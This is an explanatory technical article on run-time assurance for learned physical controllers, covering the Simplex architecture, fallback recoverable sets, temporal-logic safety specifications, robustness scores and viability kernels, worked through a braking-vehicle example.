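# Safety specifications and provable fallback policies for learned controllers

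## The parts of a guarded controller and the two things to prove

A controller is a program or device that reads measurements from a physical system and uses them, many times a second, to command its motors, valves or brakes. Engineers used to write controllers as equations they could analyse, but many newer ones are trained instead. A neural network may fly a drone better than the equations did, but nobody can check everything it might do. Run-time assurance lets engineers use such a controller anyway by pairing it with a simpler one they understand, called the fallback, and adding a switching rule that determines which of the two acts at each moment.

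The F-16 fighter carries a well-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, and the system did not need a model of how pilots behave.

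### State, action, policy and model

The state of a system is the list of quantities that determines what can happen next. For a vehicle rolling straight toward a wall, the state is the gap d to the wall in metres and the speed v toward it in metres per second. The gap alone is not enough, since a vehicle ten metres away might be parked or about to crash. If the brakes took a noticeable time to act, the state would also have to include the pressure in the brake line.

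An action is whatever a controller gets to choose, in this case the acceleration a. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The model is the mathematical description of how actions change the state, and Hobbs and colleagues write it for step-by-step time as x⁺ = F(x, u), where x is the present state, u the action and x⁺ the state one step later. For the vehicle, holding the acceleration a for a time T gives

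d⁺ = d − vT − ½aT²  and  v⁺ = v + aT,

as long as the vehicle is still moving.

The fallback brakes at 5 m/s² until the vehicle stops, then holds it there. The learned controller may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The switching rule checks the state every 0.1 s, its decision period, so a bad choice can last that long before anything corrects it. If the vehicle starts 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s, one period at full acceleration leaves it 28.985 m from the wall, moving at 10.3 m/s.

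Adding a policy to the model removes the free choice of action. The result is the closed loop, in which the present state determines the future, or confines it to a range if the model includes disturbances such as wind or a wet road. Safety is a property of the closed loop. Hobbs and colleagues insist that whether a state is safe depends on which policy will act from there. They also warn that real systems deviate from their models and that a large enough deviation voids the guarantee. For example, if a proof assumes that a vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² but its brakes manage only 4 m/s² on the day, the proof is still correct under its assumption but doesn't apply to that vehicle.

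### The Simplex architecture

The standard layout dates from the 1990s and was not designed for machine learning. A group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute wanted to make it possible to upgrade the control software of factories and defence systems. Owners often refused to change this software because a mistake could stop production. The usual protection against failure was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, pointed out that voting works against upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the rest outvote the upgraded ones, but if they upgrade a majority and make a mistake, the whole system fails.

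Their solution, which they named Simplex, was to pair components that need not agree with each other. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin work differently, for example, and need to match only in that either will keep an airliner's passengers alive. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a plasma deposition system used in semiconductor manufacturing. In a 2001 paper, Lui Sha described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". His student Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, sums up that paper by saying that the combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other.

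A Simplex system has three parts. The advanced or primary controller, now often a learned one, runs the system in normal operation and has no guarantee. The baseline, backup or safety controller is the fallback. Maderbacher et al. state that the verified fallback satisfies the specification if the system starts in a state from which the fallback can still recover. Those states form its recoverable set. The third part, the switching rule, must hand control to the fallback while the system is still in that set.

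*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting as a simple example. A slow, verified program called BubbleSort backs up a fast, unverified one. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A checker then tests in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, BubbleSort sorts the items instead. The final answer is correct whatever the fast program contains, and the proof would still hold if a person did the fast program's work.

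A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command was correct. Sha instead checks whether the state after the command would still lie within the margin of stability, and accepts the command if it would. He finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary one can stabilise.

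The layout has changed little since. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the three parts around neural networks that balance a pendulum and drive a small rover. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles and robots that rely on large general-purpose networks.

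### Why the learned controller can stay a black box

Suppose that at some check the fallback could still stop the vehicle in time. The learned controller proposes an acceleration. The switching rule uses the model to predict where the vehicle would be 0.1 s later under that acceleration, and whether the fallback could still stop it in time from there. If so, the rule accepts the proposal; otherwise the fallback acts at once, and by assumption it can stop the vehicle in time from the current state. Either way, the fallback can still stop the vehicle at the next check, so the same reasoning applies again.

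None of this depends on how the learned controller chose its proposal. A cruder rule can ignore the proposal and assume the worst one, an acceleration of 3 m/s² toward the wall. This rule depends on the learned controller only through the limit on its actions, which a component outside the network can enforce.

The original 1995 design already put conditions on the controllers' inputs and outputs and on the state of the machinery, but none on the controllers' internal states. To demonstrate it, Sha and colleagues let audience members rewrite the software balancing a pendulum while it ran, inserting any bugs they liked, and reported that control could improve but not get worse. The demonstration tested only the bugs the audience thought of, while the argument above also covers the rest.

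Hobbs and colleagues note that verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and does not have to be repeated when that controller changes. A team that retrains its learned controller every week can keep last year's proof, provided that the action limits and the model still hold.

A program can also do damage without proposing a bad action. It can overwrite the fallback's memory, or use so much processor time that the fallback runs late. Sha therefore wants engineers to verify that the simple component is protected and runs on time, as well as that it functions correctly. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under Linux in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated ones, keeps the two apart. The switching rule needs as much scrutiny as the fallback because, as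 Lin and Dolan point out, the guarantee depends on both being correct.

The black-box argument can also lead to unnecessary interventions. The proof has to hold for every possible network, including the worst one, so a rule designed for the worst proposal will sometimes take control from a network that was about to brake anyway. The proof also guarantees only safety. If a network heads for the wall at every opportunity, the vehicle stays intact but is useless, which may be part of why Hobbs and colleagues do not regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

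### Closure and convergence

The first thing to prove is that the system never leaves a certain set of states. Mathematicians call a set with this property invariant. The obvious candidate is the safe set, meaning all the states that satisfy the written safety condition, which engineers often state in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what holds over time. For the vehicle, that condition is that the gap stays above zero. But the safe set is nearly always too big. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, to take an example from Hobbs and colleagues, has not hit anything yet and is certain to. The invariant set has to leave out such doomed states, so it lies somewhere inside the safe set. (Vocabulary varies: Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and keep "safe set" for the invariant one.)

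The second thing to prove is that the fallback, after taking over, brings the system into the safer set, a smaller set of states where the learned controller may resume control. If control went back at the same boundary where the fallback took over, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, and Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and startled passengers among the consequences. If control never went back, the learned controller would be out of use after its first mistake. Some designs accept this and require a human to reset the system. That may be good enough for an emergency stop, in which case the first proof matters much more than the second.

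Dijkstra (1974) stated this pair of conditions in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, two decades before Simplex. The paper considers a ring of small machines that must take turns, although each can read only its own value and its neighbours' values. A machine may move when a test on those values is true, and the ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine may move. Dijkstra required that every move from a legitimate state lead to another legitimate state, and that the ring reach a legitimate state after finitely many moves from any starting state, whichever eligible machine moves at each step.

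In his first solution, each machine stores a whole number from 0 to K − 1. Machine 0 may move when its number equals that of its left neighbour, the last machine in the ring. It then adds one to its number, returning to 0 after K − 1. Each of the other machines may move when its number differs from its left neighbour's, and it then copies that number. For example, with three machines and K = 4, corruption might leave the values 2, 0, 1. Machines 1 and 2 may both move, so the state is illegitimate. If machine 1 moves first, the values become 2, 2, 1 and only machine 2 may move next. If machine 2 moves first, they become 2, 0, 0 and only machine 1 may move next. Either move corrects the error, and later moves do not bring it back.

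Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda set out the two conditions in 1993 and called them closure and convergence. Dijkstra's ring recovers from every state, which no vehicle can do, but Arora and Gouda require convergence only from the states that faults can push the system into. This set is larger than the set the system must return to, and neither faults nor the program's own steps may take the system outside it. A guarded controller has the same structure if we count anything the switching rule lets the learned controller do as a fault. The recoverable set is then the larger set, and the safer set is the smaller one.

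Gouda's later *Multiphase Stabilization* comes closer still, because it lets recovery begin with some of the system's actions suspended. One of its examples is in effect Dijkstra's ring with K = 2. Two values are too few, because four such machines can cycle through illegitimate states forever. But if machine 0 is suspended for long enough, the others all copy its value, and the ring stays in legitimate states after machine 0 resumes. A fallback does much the same when it suspends the learned controller, stabilizes the system and then returns control to the learned controller.

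In control engineering, the two conditions now tend to include a time limit. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, require a backup controller to keep the system inside a safe operating region and return it to a smaller preferred region by a deadline. They object that earlier backup designs guarantee safety only eventually, and over a small region.

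### What "monotonically toward safe states" can mean

We can describe a good fallback as moving the system monotonically toward safe states if we define a progress measure, a number V that is computed from the state and that the fallback must lower until the system reaches a target set. Distance from the danger is a poor choice of V because the braking vehicle, though behaving correctly, gets nearer to the wall at every check until it stops. Its speed is a better choice because it falls by 0.5 m/s in each decision period. Even with a suitable V, "monotonically" can mean three different things.

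It can mean that V never rises, so that V(x⁺) ≤ V(x). A system that starts with V at 10 or less then keeps it at 10 or less, and every set of the form "V at most c" is invariant. This helps prove closure but not convergence, since V may stay at 10 forever. In their background definitions, Adhikary and Dey wrongly say that the weak inequality gives convergence, although they design their controllers from a stronger condition.

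It can mean that V falls at every step until the system reaches the target, but if the drops shrink, V may never reach the target level. The sequence 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25, ..., whose k-th term is 1 + 1/k, falls forever without reaching 1, so a sound proof sets a minimum drop. If V drops by at least ε per step, it goes from V₀ to a target level c within (V₀ − c)/ε steps, rounded up. Adhikary and Dey instead use a fixed fraction and require V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −αV(x), with α between 0 and 1. After k steps, V is then at most (1 − α)ᵏV₀. With α = 0.1, it falls to a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps, or 2.2 s at ten checks a second. A recovery deadline can therefore be expressed as an inequality about a single step.

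Steady progress does not guarantee closure. At 30 m/s and 10 m from the wall, the fallback reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s in every full decision period, but the impact still happens about a third of a second later.

Finally, it can mean that V falls on average, which is often the most one can hope to prove under random disturbances. The condition is that, outside the target, the expected value of V(x⁺) is at most V(x) − ε. If V is never negative, the expected number of steps to the target is then at most V₀/ε. V can still rise in individual runs. Suppose that V falls by 2 with probability 0.8 and rises by 3 with probability 0.2, independently at each step. V falls by 1 per step on average, but if it starts at 10, it has a 1 in 25 chance of reaching 16 after two steps. A proof that relies on the average must therefore also bound the chance that the system leaves the safe set before it reaches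 the target.

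## Writing the safety condition in a formal language

Closure and convergence are claims about exact sets of states, and "don't hit the wall" does not specify one. Before proving anything, an engineer has to replace the English with a formula that is either true or false for each run, meaning each sequence of states the vehicle might pass through. The choice of formal language matters because some languages cannot express a deadline and most cannot express a probability.

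### Predicates and temporal operators

The simplest formulas are state predicates, which are true or false in a single state. For the vehicle, d > 0 means that it has not reached the wall. Predicates combine through "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→), but none of these can express order in time. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds operators that refer to later steps of a run:

- X p ("next") is true when p holds at the next step.
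- G p ("always") is true when p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually") is true when p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until") is true when q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. In LTL this is F street5 ∧ G ¬lot2, where each name is a predicate that holds when the robot is at that place.

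The order of the operators changes the meaning. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, while F G p means that from some step on p holds at every step. A vehicle that keeps leaving and re-entering the safer set forever satisfies G F safer but not F G safer. In English, "keep the brakes on until the light turns green" does not imply that the light will turn green, but p U q ("p until q") is false if q never happens. Once q has happened, p U q no longer constrains p.

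### Four conditions for the braking vehicle

Linear temporal logic (LTL) measures time in steps rather than seconds. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), whose predicates compare measured quantities with numbers and whose operators include time intervals. F≤3 p is true when p holds at some moment within the next 3 seconds, and G≤3 p is true when p holds throughout those 3 seconds.

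One of the conditions below uses the safer set, so the example needs a candidate for it. A state counts as safer if the vehicle could hold its speed for another half second, then brake at 5 m/s², and still stop at least 1 m from the wall. At speed v, the vehicle travels 0.5v metres in that half second and v²/10 metres while braking. The predicate "safer" therefore means d ≥ 1 + 0.5v + v²/10, which at 10 m/s is a gap of at least 16 m.

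| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never collide | G (d > 0) |
| Whenever outside the safer set, return within 3 s | G (¬safer → F≤3 safer) |
| Park 1 to 2 m from the wall within a minute, without hitting it on the way | (d > 0) U≤60 (1 ≤ d ≤ 2 ∧ v = 0) |
| Collide with probability at most one in a million during an hour | P( G≤3600 (d > 0) ) ≥ 0.999999 |

The parking formula does not constrain the vehicle after it has parked, so an engineer should keep G (d > 0) alongside it. The example's fallback cannot guarantee parking, since it stops the vehicle wherever it is. This kind of formula suits a fallback with a destination, such as one that diverts an aircraft to the nearest runway.

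The probability condition needs its time limit because a vehicle that ran forever with an independent one-in-a-million risk of crashing each hour would eventually crash with certainty. The operator P is not part of STL and belongs to probabilistic extensions of such logics. Unlike with the other operators, no single run can settle whether the condition holds, since a crash might be the one-in-a-million case that the condition allows. Proving such conditions requires a model of the random disturbances.

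### A robustness score by hand

A run that misses the wall by a centimetre and one that misses it by ten metres both satisfy G (d > 0). To tell them apart, Fainekos and Pappas's *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* gives timed temporal formulas numerical values instead of only true and false. Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* develops several such measures of how far a run is from satisfying or violating a formula.

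The usual score for a formula is computed from the scores of its parts. A predicate f > k scores f − k. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over its interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. For p U q ("p until q"), each moment in the interval gets the lower of q's score at that moment and p's lowest score up to then, and the formula's score is the highest of these values. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it doesn't, and a score of zero is compatible with either.

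Suppose the fallback takes over when the vehicle is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. After t seconds of braking, the gap is 12 − 10t + 2.5t², until the vehicle stops at t = 2. The last column below gives the score of "safer", which is d − 1 − 0.5v − v²/10.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Score of "safer" (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.625 | −2.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
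| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.625 | −0.25 |
| 2 and later | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The smallest gap is 2 m, so G (d > 0) scores 2. Any other run whose gap always differs from this one's by less than 2 m also avoids the wall. For the return condition, the highest score of "safer" in the 3 seconds after any moment is 1, so the whole formula scores 1. With a deadline of 1.5 s, the highest score in the first 1.5 s would be −0.25, so the run would fail by 0.25 m.

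The vehicle enters the safer set after 1.6 s, which leaves 1.4 s to spare, but a score in metres doesn't show this. Donzé and Maler therefore measure robustness in time as well as in space. The score also depends on the units. If an engineer adds a speed limit to the formula, "and" will compare metres with metres per second, and the result means little unless the engineer scales the quantities sensibly.

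A good score on one run does not prove that other runs will score well. The score is mainly useful in testing, where an algorithm can adjust the starting state or the disturbances to lower the score until it finds a failing run. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) describes this use.

### Every run and some run

An STL formula is true or false of a single run, but a proof has to cover every run. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic includes the system in the formula as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary commands with differential equations. If α is a hybrid program, [α] p means that p holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩ p means that p holds after at least one.

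Let "brake" be the program in which the gap shrinks at rate v, the speed falls at 5 m/s² and a clock t advances, for as long as v ≥ 0. The claim that the fallback avoids the wall becomes

v ≥ 0 ∧ d > v²/10 → [brake] d > 0.

The differential equation may stop after any length of time, including zero, so "after every run" covers every moment on the way as well as the final standstill. The claim that it returns to the safer set in time becomes

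0 ≤ v ≤ 14 ∧ d ≥ 1 + v²/10 ∧ t = 0 → ⟨brake⟩ (safer ∧ t ≤ 3).

The "some run" operator is harmless here because the only open choice is how long to wait. Using it would be a serious mistake if the program also contained wind, because the formula would then be true whenever some gust could bring the vehicle back. The operator can also express danger. If α is the vehicle under the learned controller, ⟨α⟩ d ≤ 0 means that a collision is possible, which is the negation of [α] d > 0.

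The logic is less convenient for events in the middle of a run. Ahmad (2021) notes in *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems* that it is used to reason about end states, while signal temporal logic (STL) refers to time intervals. The paper combines the two so that engineers can prove some STL formulas about hybrid programs. The proof rules matter mainly for the switching rule.

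### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite runs, and extend any run that ends by repeating its last state forever. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, call such a beginning a bad prefix, which is the common term. For G (d > 0), any beginning in which the gap reaches zero is a bad prefix.

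Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that any finite sequence of states can be extended to satisfy. "Return to the safer set eventually" is a liveness property, since a vehicle that has stayed out for a year might still come back tomorrow. The definition covers every conceivable sequence of states, including physically impossible ones. The property is therefore still a liveness property for a vehicle that can never return because it is parked half a metre from the wall with no reverse gear.

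Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "return within 3 s" is a safety property because a stretch of more than 3 s outside the safer set is a bad prefix. An "until" without a deadline, such as "do not collide until parked", combines the safety property that the vehicle does not collide before parking with the liveness property that it eventually parks, so it belongs to neither class.

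Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. Given a property P, let S be the set of runs with no bad prefix for P, and let L contain every run except those that are in S but violate P. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P, and S is a safety property. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning is a bad prefix, all its continuations lie outside S and therefore in L. Otherwise, some continuation satisfies P and so lies in L.

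The split between safety and liveness matters because the two parts need different proofs. According to Alpern and Schneider, safety rests on an invariance argument and liveness on a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity cannot keep falling forever. In a guarded controller, the invariant set is used for the first argument and the progress measure for the second. A return condition with a deadline is formally a safety property, but engineers will usually still prove it with a progress measure, because they have to show that the fallback arrives in time.

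### What a switching rule can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks a rule. The monitor's decisions can depend only on the past, so it can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce a rule such as "return eventually", because a program that has not yet returned might still do so.

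A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. Stopping the program does not stop the clock, so the monitor cannot prevent the deadline from passing. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, stopping the program works. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) formalizes this by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because the violation occurs on a clock tick, which it cannot block.

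By Schneider's result, a monitor that can only halt execution cannot enforce "return within 3 s". A switching rule can enforce this requirement if it calls the fallback early enough, because the fallback supplies the action needed to return.

For the vehicle, suppose that a limiter caps the speed at 14 m/s and that a timer c counts the seconds since the last check in the safer set. If the vehicle can still stop at least 1 m from the wall, braking brings it into the safer set within v/5 seconds, at the latest when it stops. One more period under the learned controller can add 0.1 s to the timer and 0.3 m/s to the speed. The rule may therefore allow that period only if

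c + 0.1 + (v + 0.3)/5 ≤ 3

and the vehicle could still stop 1 m short afterwards. At 10 m/s the inequality holds up to c = 0.84 s, so the fallback must take over by the check at 0.9 s. A rule that tested only whether the vehicle could still stop would not be enough, because the learned controller could creep along just outside the safer set for longer than 3 s.

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) build in such timers automatically. They translate the STL formula into an automaton with a clock and combine it with the model of the machine, so the recoverable set depends on elapsed time as well as physical quantities. Their method covers "always", "within t seconds" and "whenever A happens, B follows within t seconds". They knew of no earlier Simplex design that enforced anything beyond a plain "always".

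The rule can enforce "return within 3 s", which implies "return eventually". Schneider allows this substitution but warns that a stronger rule may forbid acceptable behaviour, in this case any excursion of 4 s. No deadline is the most permissive, since a longer one always permits more. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) state more generally, in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, that a safety specification of the form G p has a single most permissive controller if any controller can meet it, while liveness specifications lack one. Abate and colleagues exclude liveness from run-time assurance because, they argue, ensuring it amounts to designing the whole controller.

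A three-valued monitor returns one of three verdicts on a run so far: satisfied, violated or inconclusive. For G (d > 0), it never returns "satisfied", and it returns "inconclusive" until the vehicle hits the wall, even if a crash is already certain. The switching rule therefore cannot wait for a "violated" verdict.

### Wrong specifications and tests that expose them

Proving that a controller satisfies a formula doesn't show that it is safe if the formula is wrong, and people are bad at spotting wrong formulas by reading them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a simple capture-the-flag game and asked whether given signal temporal logic (STL) constraints guaranteed a win. With three answers to choose from, they were right 45 per cent of the time. They did better when the constraints were valid and were mostly wrong when the constraints allowed a loss, which is the case that matters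 for safety. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

Writing formulas is no easier. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers and found that most errors arose in turning English into LTL. The project began after two of the research team heard a roboticist give a short LTL tutorial with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. It seems safer to test a specification the way programmers test code.

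A common error is to write an implication that holds only because its left side is false. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, discuss a requirement that permits manual override in an automatic mode except under two conditions, e and h. GPT-5 mini produced G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), where a means that the automatic mode is active and p that override is permitted. When e holds, the left side is false, so the formula allows override even though the requirement forbids it. This error can be caught by writing down a run that breaks the requirement, here one with override permitted while e holds, and checking that the formula is false for it.

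An implication can also be true only because its trigger never occurs. On a vehicle capped at 14 m/s, G (v > 20 → F≤3 safer) is true of every controller, including one that drives into the wall. An engineer can detect this by replacing the right side with "false" and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the trigger never occurs, and the original proof did not show that the controller responds safely to it.

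Missing assumptions about the environment are harder to see. G (d > 0) can be proved only if the wall stays where it is and the brakes work. A solver or simulator can help find missing assumptions by searching all possible behaviours of the environment for a run in which the fallback fails. If the fallback fails because the wall moves, the specification lacks an assumption about walls. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to write such assumptions into explicit contracts between components, covering sensor quality, delays and operating conditions, among other things. For unmapped territory, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe until the robot has seen it, so they don't have to assume that the way is clear.

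*A Science of CPS Robustness* points out that a formula of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" guarantees nothing once the assumption fails, even slightly. If a vehicle is 11 m from a wall at 10 m/s and its brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. Yet the formula "if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², there is no collision" is still true, because its assumption is false. The paper proposes a version of LTL with five truth values, designed so that a small breach of the assumption leads to only a small breach of the guarantee. A simpler test is to weaken each assumption a little and see how much worse the outcome gets.

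A safety condition can be impossible to meet, for example when one team requires the vehicle to stop at least 1 m from the wall and another requires it to stop within half a metre. A satisfiability checker detects such contradictions by searching for a run that makes all the formulas true. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficiently checking whole sets of STL requirements as an important open problem.

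Other conditions are logically consistent, but the machine cannot meet them. At 5 m/s and 3 m from the wall, the vehicle needs 2.5 m to stop, so it ends up half a metre from the wall, outside the safer set, and stays there if it cannot reverse. A vehicle with stronger brakes could meet the condition, so a satisfiability checker without a model of the brakes finds no fault. The test has to use the model to compute the states from which some policy can meet the condition, and then check that the system always starts in one of them.

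Logical checks cannot find a harm that the specification omits. If the fallback brakes so hard that the car behind hits the controlled car, G (d > 0) is still true, and the state doesn't include the car behind. Schneider describes the same problem in software. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the predicate "send" covers every way of sending, including those deep in the system. The best available test is to ask people who have not seen the formula to describe accidents, then write each accident as a run and evaluate the formula on it. If an accident satisfies the formula, the specification has omitted a harm. If the formula cannot express the accident at all, the state is missing a quantity.

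### Translation by language models

Engineers increasingly use language models to draft formulas. In November 2026, Schön and colleagues tested two current models and their own small translator, which runs on board a robot. They counted a translation as correct only if a checking tool found it logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small onboard translator |
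|---|---|---|---|
| 678 robot errands | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The onboard translator chooses among fixed answers to questions about the instruction, so it always produces a well-formed formula. It translates an errand or rover command in about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Even the best result on the rover leaves about 17 of the 599 commands wrong, and some rover commands involve explosives.

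Requirements from real documents are messier. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 from existing software specifications and had six models, all since superseded, translate them into formulas. The share of first attempts that were correct ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. The most frequent fault, which occurred 32 times, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. These errors are the dangerous ones because a proof of such a formula may well succeed.

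Much of the remaining difficulty is in grounding, which means connecting words to the right predicates of a particular system. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English and Walker (2025) found that existing translators handled the logic almost perfectly but struggled with grounding. *GinSign* (2025) reports that one of these translators, Lang2LTL, got the operators right every time in three settings. When the predicates also had to match the system, its accuracy fell to 73.6 per cent for traffic lights, 59.0 for search and rescue and 38.8 for a warehouse.

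Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. Zheng and colleagues want every generated specification checked for syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, a traceable link to the original requirement and agreement with observed behaviour. On the benchmark in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2 per cent of the system's formulas were well formed, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning, so more than half of its outputs passed the checks and were wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that engineers define the predicates themselves before asking a model for the formula, and inspect every implication by hand.

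## Computing the states from which safety can still be kept

The condition d > 0 also holds in states where a collision is already unavoidable, so it isn't enough to determine when the fallback has to take over. Without a speed limiter, for example, the vehicle might be 39 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² from that speed takes 40 m, so the vehicle would hit the wall at about 3 m/s even if the fallback started at once.

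For this vehicle, a little algebra separates the lost states from the others. After t seconds of braking, the gap is d − vt + 2.5t². It is smallest when the vehicle stops, at t = v/5, and is then d − v²/10. The fallback's recoverable set is therefore

d ≥ v²/10,

which means 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. (Exactly on the boundary, the vehicle stops as it touches the wall, so a strict reading of d > 0 excludes those states.) If the brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the worst case decides, and the condition becomes d ≥ v²/8, or 50 m at 20 m/s.

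Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of parabola and label the states beyond it "inevitable collision states". The method is to find the worst moment of the fallback's run and require that moment to be safe. Few systems have a formula for the whole run, so engineers usually have to compute the set numerically.

### One fallback or any policy

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) defines a set of states as recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the fallback's action never leads out of it. Any union of recoverable sets is also recoverable, so there is a single largest recoverable set.

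Simulating the learned controller a few seconds ahead cannot replace computing this set. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with three states: a start, a middle state and a crash. The untrusted controller moves the system from the start to the middle, and from there both it and the fallback controller lead to the crash. A rule that looks one step ahead allows the first move because the middle state is not itself unsafe. Looking ten steps ahead fails in the same way if the system must pass through a longer chain of such states before it crashes. In their simulations of cars and aircraft, systems using rules of this kind violated the safety condition in some scenarios.

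The recoverable set can also be needlessly small. If, in the example, the untrusted controller could return from the middle state to the start but the fallback could not, the fallback's recoverable set would contain only the start. A rule based on that set would never let the untrusted controller act, even though that controller could run safely forever.

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some policy could keep the system safe. Suppose that the vehicle's brakes can deliver 8 m/s² but the fallback uses only 5 m/s², to spare the passengers. At 20 m/s, the viability kernel starts 25 m from the wall and the fallback's recoverable set starts at 40 m. Between 25 m and 40 m, a policy that brakes harder could stop the vehicle in time, but this fallback can't. The switching rule has to use 40 m because it will hand control to this fallback. The viability kernel is more useful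 to the designer because it shows that a better fallback could gain at most 15 m at that speed, and that no fallback can keep the system safe if it starts outside the kernel.

### Deleting states with no safe successor

If the model has finitely many states, a simple algorithm finds the viability kernel. Start with all the safe states. Delete every state in which each available action might lead out of the remaining set, and repeat until a round deletes nothing. In symbols, S₀ is the safe set and

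Sₖ₊₁ = { x in Sₖ : some action u gives F(x, u, w) in Sₖ for every disturbance w }.

The order of "some action" and "every disturbance" matters, since the controller must choose before it knows what the disturbance will be.

A crude model of the vehicle on an icy road has eight states. The vehicle has stopped, has crashed, or is moving at slow or fast speed one, two or three cells from the wall. Holding speed moves a slow vehicle one cell and a fast one two cells. Braking stops a slow vehicle, though it may slide one cell first. Braking a fast vehicle makes it slow after it has moved one or two cells. The ice determines how far a braking vehicle moves, and a vehicle that reaches the wall crashes.

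| State | Braking may lead to | Holding speed leads to | Round of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | stopped | stopped | never |
| 3 cells, slow | stopped | 2 cells, slow | never |
| 2 cells, slow | stopped | 1 cell, slow | never |
| 1 cell, slow | stopped or crashed | crashed | 1 |
| 3 cells, fast | 2 or 1 cells, slow | 1 cell, fast | 2 |
| 2 cells, fast | 1 cell, slow, or crashed | crashed | 1 |
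| 1 cell, fast | crashed | crashed | 1 |
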